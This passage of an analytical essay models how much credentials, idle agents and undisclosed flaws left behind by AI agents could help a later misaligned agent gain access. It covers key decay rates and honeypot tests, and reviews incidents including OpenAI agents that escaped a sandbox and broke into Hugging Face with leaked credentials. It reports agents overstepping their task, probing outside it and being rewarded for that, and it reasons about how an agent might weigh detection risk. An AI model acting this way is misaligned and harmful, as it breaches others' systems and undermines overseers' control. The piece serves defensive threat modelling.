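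This gap may close as agents improve. *Superintelligence 8* notes that an AI with a few narrow skills could use them to develop others, for example by using its skill in AI research to give itself social skills. It could presumably develop hacking skills in the same way. Carlsmith points out that developers can't keep a full superintelligence weak at any cognitive task, because a superintelligence is by definition vastly better than humans at all of them. The substitution reply is therefore much stronger for a superintelligence than for the lopsided agents likely to come first. Incident reports and test results are better evidence of how well present agents can gain fresh access than reasoning about skill profiles.

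### The decay reply

Even valuable leftover access may be gone by the time an agent wants it. Tokens expire, administrators close accounts, companies replace servers, and criminals find some of the keys first. If half of the remaining leftovers stopped working every three months (an invented figure, since real lifetimes vary widely), only one in 256 would still work after two years. A coherent misaligned agent that arrived two years from now would then find almost none of the access that today's agents left behind.

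It could still find plenty from the agents of the month before. Take a group of companies whose agents leave behind 100 working credentials a month. If half of the credentials die every three months at a steady rate, each lasts about 4.3 months on average. The number in existence then settles at

100 per month × 4.3 months = 430.

The number of forgotten keys stays near 430 no matter when the misaligned agent arrives. Giving agents ten times as much work would raise it to about 4,300 unless cleanup improved. Decay is a good reason not to worry that today's forgotten keys will help an agent years from now, but it doesn't address the concern that new keys will keep appearing.

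Decay protects more against the rare leftovers that would be most useful. If a credential with control over a whole cloud platform leaked once every two years and lasted 4.3 months on average, one would be available about a sixth of the time. A patient agent could wait for the next one, but waiting would give its developers more time to discover what it wants or to replace it.

Competition for leftover access reduces its quality as well as its quantity. Someone else may spend a forgotten payment balance first, and a criminal who uses an old password carelessly may prompt the company to change it. Outsiders tend to take whatever is valuable and easy to find, so what remains for a later agent will often be worthless or well hidden. Competition matters less inside a company, where an agent working there may see files that no outsider has been able to search.

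Better AI could make decay much faster, because defenders would have it too. Carlsmith expects earlier generations of AI to do a good deal of security work before a superintelligence exists, and finding forgotten credentials looks like a suitable task for them. If they cut the average lifetime from 4.3 months to one day, the number of leftover credentials would fall from 430 to about three. But the AIs doing this work may be misaligned, and Carlsmith warns that AIs used to harden a system might intentionally leave vulnerabilities in it. The company would then be worse off than if it had skipped the cleanup, because it would think the problem was solved and stop looking.

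The decay reply also works only if there is a delay between agents leaving access behind and another agent wanting it. There is no delay if a working agent's own goals change during deployment, which Redwood Research thinks might happen. The decay reply depends on defenders cleaning up well, while the substitution reply is most convincing where defences are weak, so the two may not both hold in the same place.

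### Leftovers as a liability

Using an old key can leave an agent worse off than ignoring it. Carlsmith expects that when an AI tries to gain power and fails, people will often have caught it trying or taken the power back. Someone may be monitoring old access, and an agent that finds a key usually can't tell who else knows about it.

To put this in terms of uplift, let w be the chance that a leftover works and t the chance that using it exposes the agent and ends its plans. Otherwise nothing happens and the agent falls back on fresh access. An agent that tries the leftover first succeeds with probability w + (1 − w − t)F. Subtracting F gives

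U = w(1 − F) − tF.

The new term, tF, is the chance that the leftover ruins an attempt that would otherwise have succeeded. With w at 0.3 and t at 0.05, trying the leftover raises the chance of success by 0.23 for an agent whose F is 0.2 and lowers it by 0.015 for an agent whose F is 0.9. The capable agent has more to lose because it would probably have succeeded without the leftover. This somewhat strengthens the substitution reply, since a capable agent may have a reason to leave old access alone even when picking it up takes no effort. It could also try fresh access first and keep the leftover as a fallback, but a failed break-in may expose the agent before it can use the leftover.

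Defenders can raise t by planting credentials that no legitimate program uses, so that any attempt to use one sets off an alarm. These traps work best alongside good cleanup. With five traps among 500 real leftovers, an agent that picks one at random hits a trap about 1% of the time. If the company removes all but five of the real ones, the chance rises to 50%, which makes experimenting too risky for the agent.

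Developers could also test the agent by planting a key where it will find it while working, then seeing whether it reports, ignores or uses the key. Carlsmith describes a related method for AIs that monitor other AIs, in which developers feed the monitor synthetic bad outputs and check that it flags them. An agent that knows about such tests has to treat every convenient key as a possible test, and may behave well for that reason alone. That would protect real leftover access too, but developers would learn little about what the agent would do if it were sure nobody was watching.

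Even without traps, out-of-date access carries a risk. A failed attempt to use a cancelled key may appear in a log, and defenders have good reason to ask why someone is trying a key that has had no proper use for a year. Old notes carry a less obvious risk. If they describe a manager as careless with invoices, but that manager has since left, the agent may send its false invoice to a careful successor.

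## How long leftover access stays usable

The reply that leftover access decays holds only if old access stops working well before a coherent misaligned agent arrives. Nobody seems to have measured how long the credentials that AI agents leave behind keep working. Two security companies have published the closest figures, one for keys that leaked into public code and the other for idle agents inside companies.

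### Leaked keys after three or four years

GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked credentials, scans public code on GitHub for passwords, keys and tokens that programmers have written into their files, and later retests some of the keys it finds. According to its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), nearly 70% of the credentials the company had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2025, and over 64% still worked in January 2026.

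These figures imply a half-life, the time in which half of the keys stop working. If keys fail at a constant rate, the share still working after t years is (1/2)^(t/h), where h is the half-life. Setting that share to 0.64 gives

h = t × ln 2 / ln(1/0.64) ≈ 1.55t.

GitGuardian confirmed that the keys worked at various dates in 2022, so by January 2026 each had had three to four years to fail. That implies a half-life of about 4.7 to 6.2 years. With a half-life of five years, about three-quarters of today's leftover access would still work in two years. With the three-month half-life invented for the decay reply, only one in 256 would.

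The keys don't fail at a constant rate, though. GitGuardian found that 77% of the keys leaked in 2025 still worked, compared with 70% from 2024, 66% from 2023 and 64% from 2022. The 2025 keys were only about six months old on average, and nearly a quarter had already stopped working, a pace that implies a half-life of about 16 months. Yet the 2022 keys had three more years to fail, and their survival rate is only 13 points lower. Owners apparently cancel a leaked key fairly soon or not at all, although the mix of keys may also differ from year to year. A key that has survived its first year or two will therefore probably survive the next year too.

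GitGuardian says keys stay valid because replacing one can break whatever depends on it. Copies of the same key may be in build systems, several code repositories and a supplier's settings, and a team that can't find them all may decide to do nothing. This is a better explanation for keys that are still in use than for leftovers. Cancelling a true leftover would break nothing, but someone first has to be confident that it is a leftover.

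The 64% figure probably overstates how long a typical credential lasts. It covers only keys that worked when GitGuardian first tested them, so the sample is unlikely to include tokens that expired within an hour or that their owners cancelled at once. Most credentials that a searcher finds can't be confirmed to work. GitGuardian analysed 33,185 different secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 machines, and confirmed that 3,760 of them, or 11%, were still valid. It also found 24,008 secrets in files that connect AI models to outside tools, and confirmed that 8.8% were valid. Both percentages are minimums, because GitGuardian can't test many kinds of secret.

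Whether a key works also depends heavily on where it is stored. GitGuardian scanned code servers and stores of packaged software that companies had accidentally left open to the internet. Among the keys to code-hosting services that it found, 2% of those on the code servers were valid, compared with 40% of those in the packaged software. GitGuardian concludes that a key is more likely to work the closer it is to a running product. An agent that maintains live systems would leave its keys close to running products.

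Other differences between public leaks and an agent's leftovers could make the estimate too low or too high. GitGuardian emails programmers when it finds their keys in public code, and sent 2.5 million such alerts in 2025. Nobody sends an alert about a key in a private settings file, so private leftovers may last longer. But public code also includes many abandoned hobby projects, whose keys may stay valid for years because they give access to nothing anyone cares about. GitGuardian rates about 10% of valid secrets as inherently low-impact.

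The vendor also has a commercial interest in the result. Its report ends with an offer of a free trial, and a high survival rate helps sell its products. Nobody independent appears to have repeated the retest, so the five-year half-life is best treated as a plausible figure for one kind of neglected credential.

### Agents that nobody runs

Arrakis Security, which also sells protection, examined thousands of AI agents in its customers' working systems over 12 weeks. According to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*, about 76% of the agents still switched on had not run for 60 days, and 44% had not run for 180 days. These idle agents kept their credentials and connections. Across the whole sample, 19% of agents had keys or tokens in their settings that never expired. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, said that nobody removes anything because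 in most companies nobody owns it.

An agent that hasn't run for 60 days isn't necessarily abandoned, because some agents run only once a quarter. Arrakis's customers may also have more untracked agents than most companies, since a company with hundreds of them has more reason to hire Arrakis than a company with three.

The two percentages describe how long agents have been idle, but they also give a rough estimate of how long access will last if companies abandon agents at a steady rate and remove a fixed share of the abandoned ones each month. Of the agents idle for at least 60 days, 58% had been idle for at least 180. Under those assumptions, companies remove about 42% of abandoned agents within 120 days, which gives a half-life of about five months.

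The five-month estimate is probably too short. If the number of agents is growing, the sample contains too many recently abandoned ones. An agent that still runs every quarter also counts towards the 60-day figure but not the 180-day one. Correcting for either would lengthen the estimate. Deleting an agent may also leave its keys working, so access could last longer than the agent does. Even so, five months is far below GitGuardian's figure, and the gap shows how little anyone knows about how long agents' access lasts.

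### From lifetime to stock

The number of working leftovers settles at the rate at which new ones are left multiplied by their mean life, as in the earlier example of 430 forgotten keys. If leftovers fail at a constant rate, their mean life is the half-life divided by ln 2, so a half-life of five years means a mean life of about 7.2 years, or 2,630 days. An organisation whose agents leave ten leftovers a day would then have about 26,000 working at any time, compared with 300 if every leftover lasted exactly 30 days.

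The larger stock takes much longer to build up. At ten new leftovers a day, the organisation with the five-year half-life would have about 3,400 working leftovers after one year and about 13,000 after five. The organisation with the 30-day limit would reach its full 300 within a month. Most companies haven't used agents for long, so if their leftovers do last for years, their stock is still far below the level it will reach.

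An average lifetime also doesn't show which leftovers make up most of the stock. Suppose nine of the ten leftovers created each day expire after 30 days, but the tenth is a kind the expiry rule doesn't cover, with a half-life of five years. The nine contribute 270 to the stock and the tenth contributes about 2,600, or about 90% of what a later agent could find. Shortening the 30-day limit to a week would remove only about 7% of the stock, whereas applying the 30-day limit to the exceptions would remove nearly 90%.

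### Two thefts with old credentials

Intruders have used credentials that their owners should have cancelled weeks or years earlier. People had left those credentials usable, but cleanup would fail in much the same ways if AI agents had left them.

Cloudflare runs a network that protects and speeds up websites. On October 18, 2023, it discovered an attack that began at Okta, a company that manages Cloudflare employees' logins. *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise*, by Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues, reported that a prompt response had contained the attack. But thousands of Cloudflare's credentials had leaked, and staff had failed to replace four of them. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, later explained that staff had wrongly believed nobody used those four.

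An intruder, probably working for a state, began trying the leftover credentials on November 14, 27 days after Cloudflare discovered the earlier attack. The intruder reached the company's internal wiki, its bug database and some of its source code, but no customer data. Cloudflare detected the intruder on November 23 and had cut off all of the intruder's access by the next day. The company then replaced more than 5,000 credentials, in an effort that was its highest priority for over a month.

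Staff failed to cancel the four credentials because they wrongly judged them harmless, not because cancelling them was hard. Nobody seemed to be using them, which is true of all leftover access. A short expiry period might not have helped much, since a 30-day key issued on the day Cloudflare discovered the attack would still have worked when the intruder first tried it.

The intruder also created its own account two days after it started, so that it could keep its access if Cloudflare cancelled the credential it had used to get in. A leftover credential needs to work only once for an intruder to do this, and the intruder's access can then outlast the credential.

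The second case involved much older credentials. From the spring of 2024, a criminal group used stolen credentials to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other companies. The group copied the customers' data and tried to extort money from them. Mandiant, the Google-owned firm that investigated, says in its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) that it found no evidence that anyone had broken into Snowflake's own systems. Drawing on Mandiant's findings, Pernet (2024) reports in *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* that the group took data from about 165 organisations.

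Most of the credentials came from earlier malware infections, some dating back to 2020, according to a Mandiant statement quoted by SecurityWeek. TechTarget reports that Mandiant and Snowflake jointly found that at least 79.7% of the accounts the group used had previously had credentials exposed. Criminals had therefore held the oldest passwords for up to about four years, and the owners had never changed them. The accounts also lacked a second login step and any limit on which networks could connect.

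Neither case shows how often old credentials work, because people don't write incident reports about passwords that failed. Stolen credentials circulate in large numbers in a criminal market, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Executive Edition* (2025). A group that tries enough of them can therefore find many victims even if most no longer work.

A misaligned agent would probably have gained more from a leftover credential at Cloudflare than from one at a careless Snowflake customer, although the careless customer had more of them. The intruder at Cloudflare tried to enter many other systems but was stopped by access controls and physical security keys, so the intrusion depended mostly on the four old credentials. The Snowflake customers were lax about both cancelling passwords and controlling entry, so another method might have worked against them. Mandiant's wider figures for 2024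 also suggest this, since 35% of the cloud intrusions it investigated began with stolen credentials and 39% with phishing emails.

### Expiry rules and short-lived tokens

A credential with a built-in expiry date stops working even if everyone forgets about it. Website certificates, which prove a site's identity, always have an expiry date. GitGuardian, working with Google, matched about 45,000 leaked private keys to certificates. About half of those keys belonged to a certificate that was valid when the key leaked, but by September 2025 only 2,600 of the certificates were still valid. That is roughly one for every nine keys that leaked while their certificate was valid, whereas about two-thirds of the ordinary credentials from 2022 still worked. The comparison is loose because the keys leaked over many years, but the difference is large.

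Some organisations that issue credentials now make them expire much sooner. One is GitHub, which runs npm, a public library of JavaScript code where programmers publish using access tokens. In 2025, malware called Shai-Hulud spread through npm using these tokens, according to heise online's *After major attack*. New tokens that allow publishing now last seven days by default, down from 30, and at most 90 days, where there used to be no limit, according to GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025). Since December 2025, programmers who log in have received a token that expires after two hours, according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025).

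At ten new leftovers a day, the choice of lifetime changes the eventual stock by a factor of more than 30,000.

| Lifetime of each leftover | Working leftovers at any time |
|---|---|
| Two hours | Fewer than one on average |
| 7 days | 70 |
| 30 days | 300 |
| 90 days | 900 |
| Half-life of five months, the rough estimate for idle agents | 2,200 |
| Half-life of five years, close to GitGuardian's figure for leaked keys | 26,000 |

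These limits have gaps. The 90-day maximum covers tokens that allow publishing, not read-only ones, and it applies to one service. Automated programs also have to renew their tokens, which GitHub concedes is difficult to do often. It recommends that they use a temporary credential issued for a single job.

Short-lived tokens can also provide long-lasting access if they can be renewed. Many services give a program a token that expires within hours, together with a longer-lived credential for requesting the next one. If that second credential stays in an abandoned agent's settings, a later agent can keep using it to get new tokens. How long the access lasts then depends on the longest-lived credential in the chain.

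### Mass revocation and shared fate

Issuers can also cancel a whole class of credentials at once, without waiting for the owners to act. On December 9, 2025, GitHub permanently revoked every "classic" npm token, an older type with broad permissions.

GitHub also shortened the lives of newer tokens after issuing them. In September 2025 it told users that existing tokens of the newer type would keep their expiry dates. But by November, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), it had capped existing tokens that allow publishing at 90 days and moved any expiry date after February 3, 2026 to that day. An agent that had stored such tokens in October and relied on their original expiry dates could have lost all of them that day.

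Mass revocation can be slow because it disrupts the work of people who still depend on the old credentials. In September, GitHub announced its initial plan to revoke the classic tokens in mid-November, so anyone holding a stolen one had more than two months to use it. But mass revocation can also work when warning the owners doesn't. When GitGuardian told about 600 organisations that their certificate keys had leaked, fewer than 10% replied. The authorities that had issued the certificates then revoked them all.

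Issuers have acted faster in an emergency. Drift is a customer-chat product made by the company Salesloft, and many businesses had connected it to their records in Salesforce, a customer database. Starting on August 8, 2025, a thief used Drift's tokens to copy data from many of them. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled every active Drift token on August 20. The cancellation applied to every business, whether or not it had noticed anything.

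The cancellation left other stolen credentials usable. On August 28, Google found that the thief had also used tokens for a separate Drift email connection, and it cancelled those too. Larsen and colleagues judge that the thief mainly wanted to find more credentials in the stolen data, including passwords and keys to other cloud services. Cancelling the Drift tokens didn't disable these, so each business had to find and replace its own.

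Leftovers that one decision can cancel share a fate, and this changes how much a large collection is worth. Suppose a later agent knows of twenty old keys, each with a 10% chance of still working. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one works is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88.

If a single sweep either cancelled all twenty keys or never took place, the probability that at least one still works is 10%. The expected number of working keys is two whether they are cancelled independently or together, so it can't distinguish the two cases. For an agent with an F of 0.2, the uplift would be 0.70 if the keys are cancelled independently and 0.08 if they are cancelled together.

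Most real collections fall in between. If four issuers each control five of the twenty keys, and each issuer's keys either all work or all fail, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. Leftover credentials from many companies and services are therefore more useful than the same number from one.

Sweeps also miss things, as Cloudflare's did. Say there is a 90% chance that the sweep takes place, but that it overlooks each key with a probability of 2%. The chance that the agent has at least one working key is then

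0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.98²⁰) ≈ 0.40.

Even when a sweep catches 98% of keys, the few it misses raise the agent's chance of success from 10% to 40%, because the agent needs only one working key. The catch rate is an average over all the keys, so it can be high even when a usable key remains.

A plan that needs several leftovers at once is more likely to work if they expire together. In the earlier example of a pair, each leftover had a 30% chance of still working, but the chance that both did was only 9% because they expired independently. If they always expired together, it would be 30%. A misaligned agent that has to combine permissions would therefore do better if they all came from the same neglected system, while one that can use any one of many keys would do better if the keys came from different issuers.

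### Flaws that nobody has disclosed

The best-known figures on how long knowledge of an unrepaired security flaw stays useful come from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 report by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation. Federal Times reported that they had access to a private collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, and that the public still didn't know about 40% of them.

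*Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017) reports that the flaws lasted 6.9 years on average between private discovery and public disclosure. After a year, outsiders had discovered only about 5.7% of a given collection. SiliconANGLE's *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time* (2017) adds that a quarter of the flaws lasted less than 1.51 years and a quarter more than 9.5 years.

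A constant failure rate fits this spread fairly well. With a mean life of 6.9 years, it predicts that a quarter of flaws would be gone within 2.0 years and a quarter would last more than 9.6. The half-life is about 4.8 years, close to the lower estimate for leaked keys. But an agent couldn't easily tell which of its stored flaws would last. Ablon and Bogart found no pattern in which ones did, and severe flaws didn't disappear faster than minor ones, as The Intercept (2017) reported.

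People in the field disputed the numbers at the time. Brown, a supplier of such flaws at the company Exodus, told Motherboard that the average life he saw was closer to one year, with a maximum of three (*Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that the collection was small and may have been unusual. It also notes that public disclosure is a poor proxy for how often a rival finds the same flaw and keeps it secret, which is what critics most wanted to know.

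All of this predates AI systems that search for flaws, and nobody seems to have repeated the measurement since. Such systems would probably shorten the life of flaws, but it is harder to predict by how much. If AI made flaws come to light three times as fast, their mean life would fall from 6.9 years to 2.3, and at ten times the speed it would fall to about eight months. Attackers can still use a flaw after its disclosure until owners install the repair. In late 2025 attackers were using a flaw called React2Shell within days of its disclosure, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report*.

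AI discovery of flaws should reduce the uplift from stored flaws, whether defenders or attackers do more of it. If defenders find and repair flaws sooner, an old agent's notes go out of date and L falls. If a later agent can find new flaws itself, F rises and it needs the notes less. The effect on keys is less even, because AI agents that search public code for leaked secrets may use up existing keys without making it any harder to leave new ones behind. An old note about a flaw would stay useful longest on a server whose owner never installs repairs, but a capable agent would probably find other ways into that server.

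## How easily AI agents obtain fresh access

In the second half of 2026, AI agents broke into many real organisations. Criminals and spies directed most of these agents, but some broke in by accident during a test. The break-ins are good evidence about F, the chance that fresh access is enough, but none measures it directly. Reports of attacks rarely include the failures. F also varies with the target, how much time the agent has, and whether it can risk setting off an alarm.

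### Attacks with ARTEX

ARTEX is a free program that uses a team of AI agents to attack computer networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* (2026), a developer known as Autumn-27 released it in July 2026 for penetration testing, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A person sets the target, and the agents plan the attack, carry it out and report on each stage. On November 25, Microsoft named six Chinese and North Korean state groups that had added ARTEX to their tools.

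The FBI had already issued an alert on November 13. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) quotes the FBI's finding that some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. People with minimal technical expertise could use ARTEX against several targets at once. The article also cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that a Chinese group had used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days.

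An agent that can reliably get in within three hours has little need to prepare access years ahead, as Volt Typhoon did. But the FBI's figure covers only some successful intrusions, probably the quickest. To estimate F from CrowdStrike's 140 breaches, we would need to know how many targets the group tried. F was 14% if it tried 1,000 targets, but 0.14% if it tried 100,000.

An attacker with thousands of possible targets can do well even with a tiny chance at each. In October, intruders used ARTEX in an attack through ConnectWise, a software supplier, and then attempted to log in at more than 2,250 organisations further down the chain, according to the FBI statement in Yeni Safak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks* (2026). (The Vanguard USA describes all of these organisations as accessed, but the FBI's quoted words cover only attempts.) If the chance at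 each were one in a thousand, and the chances were independent, the probability of entering at least one would be

1 − 0.999²²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.89.

A misaligned agent is in the same position if a foothold anywhere would be enough, but not if it needs to enter a particular water company.

Microsoft found that ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques and relies on common tools, which suggests that many of its victims had ordinary weaknesses. The FBI found that the attackers mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models, partly because they are cheap and showed no observable guardrails when an attacker described the work as penetration testing. So an agent doesn't need the best available model to enter a poorly defended organisation. The substitution reply therefore also applies to agents far weaker than a superintelligence, at least when the targets are easy and a person chooses them.

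### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody told them to attack it, and they chose it for reasons other than how easy it looked to enter. The incident is therefore better evidence than the ARTEX campaigns of how an agent would fare against one particular target.

OpenAI was using a set of exercises called ExploitGym to measure how well two models could exploit security flaws. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The agents worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept them off the internet. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI notes that 198 of the 898 exercises have not been solved by any model. The agents rarely gave up on these exercises, and some inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

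On July 8, agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the server that supplied them with software packages. The next day they found a leaked login for a user's account at a storage service, and 45 minutes later they were uploading files to it. On July 10 they found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. These belonged to ordinary users, but within 19 hours the agents had extracted internal credentials from one of the company's own servers. They ran their first command inside Hugging Face on the afternoon of July 11, and less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access across several of its computing clusters.

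By July 13 they had run commands on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one machine, and copied four private code repositories. They also held credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's finding that the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, whose names and files suggest a connection to the exercises.

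The agents also entered accounts at other companies. In a July 28 update, OpenAI (2026) counted four such accounts, each at a different service, and said the agents had entered them all with credentials that were already publicly exposed. The agents used one account to relay traffic and stage files, and another to store data. They only read from the other two, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that agents had entered a few such accounts during other evaluations.

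Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). One GPT-5.6 agent obtained temporary credentials for a single production machine, but Hugging Face's systems rejected its requests for wider access. On July 20, OpenAI found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in, so those two would no longer have worked.

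F can be high even when most actions fail. If one action in a thousand made progress, 17,600 actions would make progress about 18 times, provided the failures didn't lead someone to stop the agent first.

### How long OpenAI took to notice

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face, but it missed some warning signs and failed to act on others, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been able to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test but advised that the test didn't need to stop. When the package server failed on July 4, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on July 7, and agents were back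 on the internet the next day.

OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in on July 20, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems and 12 days after they reached the internet. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI got in touch the next day to ask, as a customer, whether its data was affected. On July 19 OpenAI received an alert about activity inside its network that seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials OpenAI had found, and learned that some no longer worked. The programmer Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident.

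Hugging Face responded more quickly. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it detected the intruders within days, partly with its own AI tools, then replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. The agents therefore had enough time to copy a file before anyone reacted, but they did not keep access to Hugging Face's systems for a month. F is lower, and probably much lower, when the aim is to keep access that long.

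It may already have fallen for the first aim too. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work, and it believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight.

### Regaining access after a cleanup

In early July, OpenAI repaired its package server by cancelling the agents' credentials, rebuilding the server and closing the flaws it knew about. Later agents had to gain access afresh, which made the repair a rough, unintended experiment on what old access is worth. The agents reached the internet again less than two days after the new server came online and gained administrator control in a little over seven days. In both cases they used previously unknown flaws.

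If the old access had survived, it would have saved the agents two days in the first case and a week in the second. That would have mattered little to an agent with a month to spare. But an agent that needed administrator control by July 10 would have failed without the old access, because agents tried to get that control on July 9 and couldn't. F was therefore low for these agents over three days and high over ten.

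Some of the access that looked fresh in July may have depended on earlier access, however. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the old server to reach the internet and leave one another messages. Over one of the training runs behind that model, agents increasingly probed systems outside their task, and OpenAI found that some of this behaviour had earned rewards. The model may have learned habits from that earlier access, and cancelling keys or repairing the server would not remove them.

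On July 19, agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test also used leftover access in the strict sense. They found key material that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package server. The key material still worked, and they used it to regain administrator control. This is the clearest documented case of one model benefiting from access that another left behind.

The leftover access may still have added little. Earlier agents had gained the same control twice without any, on June 26 and July 13. On July 19 itself, agents in another test took control of the machine running the package server by exploiting a flaw that was already public. The old key probably saved the later model some days of work, and may have mattered more if the test was due to end soon. OpenAI began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the day's first alert.

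### Missing safeguards and an unusual target

To measure what the models were capable of, OpenAI had run the agents without several safeguards: the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, the instructions for its coding products to stay within bounds, and the automatic review of risky actions. OpenAI later found that running a model with the public ChatGPT's software and instructions could reduce the rate at which it compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold.

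That result mainly concerns willingness. An ordinary agent becomes much less likely to try to break in, but F is the chance that a determined agent succeeds, and a misaligned agent might ignore its instructions. The automatic review bears more directly on F because a second model checks the actions, regardless of the first model's goals. In preliminary experiments, the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI tested. A misaligned agent under such a review would have a much lower F than the agents in July, unless it first escaped to a computer without the review.

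The agents also had unusual resources. OpenAI let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow, and they were more likely to probe the sandbox when they could work longer. A misaligned agent inside an ordinary customer's product would have fewer resources.

It is hard to tell how typical a target Hugging Face was. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as hardened. But Hugging Face processes files that strangers upload, which gives outsiders more ways to reach its servers than they would have at a bank or a power company. Nobody has counted the organisations that agents tried and failed to enter, so the published cases also make F look higher than it is.

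### Attempts on a practice network

In tests on practice networks, the testers record failures as well as successes. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a test in which a model must carry out a long attack from start to finish. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished it in three of ten attempts in April 2026, and a newer version finished it in six of ten in May.

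Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of the true rate. The 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65% for the April result and 26% to 88% for the May result, so the apparent doubling could easily be chance. Both results are also several months old.

An agent that can try again is much more likely to succeed than one that gets a single attempt. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. If each has a 60% chance, it is 99%. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences, which may be false on a real network that people monitor. A test without defenders can't measure how much F falls when they react, and this is probably its most important limitation.

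OpenAI cites the institute's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, which show a growing ability to keep up long attacks, and argues that the Hugging Face incident implies that such abilities carry over to real settings. The incident shows that they can, but one success against one company isn't enough to tell how often they do.

F therefore depends heavily on what the agent is trying to achieve. The first, second and fourth rows in the table are judgements based on the evidence so far, while the third uses the institute's measured rates. The last column calculates U = L(1 − F) with L = 0.3.

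| Aim | Closest evidence | F | Uplift if L is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter any one of thousands of organisations | ARTEX campaigns | Above 0.95 | Below 0.02 |
| Enter one chosen technology company within a week, with discovery soon afterwards acceptable | Hugging Face incident | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.03 to 0.21 |
| Finish a long attack on a practice network in one attempt | AI Security Institute tests | 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.21 |
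| Enter a well-defended organisation and stay unnoticed for months | No known case of an AI agent acting alone | Unknown | Anything up to 0.3 |

The second row has a wide range because it is based on a single case. The fourth row is closest to what a patient misaligned agent would need, but evidence for it is lacking.

### Credentials that other people left exposed

Much of this fresh access began with credentials that others had failed to protect. Agents at OpenAI used an exposed Hugging Face credential on May 13, then found six on May 26 and 14 more on July 10. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* quotes Microsoft's report that several ARTEX campaigns searched public code for exposed secrets. Like the misplaced GitHub token that Claude used, these credentials aren't strictly leftover access.

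Leaked credentials are plentiful, and some are valuable. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that, until May 2026, a contractor for the US cybersecurity agency CISA kept a public GitHub repository containing credentials for several highly privileged government cloud accounts and many internal CISA systems. A GitGuardian researcher flagged the repository, but an AI agent scanning public code could also have found it. Usable credentials also accumulate, since most of the leaked keys that GitGuardian retested still worked years later.

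Attackers can use exposed credentials to find more. Amazon recorded ARTEX agents' activity on decoy systems between October 3 and November 5. According to The Vanguard USA, the attackers in the most prominent campaign stole keys to AI models and used them to run the agents that searched for further credentials. These attackers were people, but a misaligned agent could do the same with keys that earlier agents had left behind. However, those leftover keys would add little if stolen keys were this easy to get.

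A high F is therefore partly a sign of poor cleanup by other people. To separate the two, let E be the chance that an exposed credential from the public supply is enough, and B the chance that the agent can break in without one. If the two routes are independent,

F = 1 − (1 − E)(1 − B),

and the uplift from agents' own leftovers becomes

U = L(1 − E)(1 − B).

Suppose E is 0.6, B is 0.5 and L is 0.3. The agent's chance of success then depends on who cleans up what.

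| What defenders remove | Agent's chance of success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.86 |
| Only agents' leftovers | 0.80 |
| Only publicly exposed credentials | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.50 |

Removing agents' leftovers lowers the chance by 0.06 while keys remain available in public code, and by 0.15 once those keys are gone. So if an agent's leftovers add little today, that may be because so many other keys are available. Cleaning up only the public code would make agents' leftovers matter more, as tightening entry security does.

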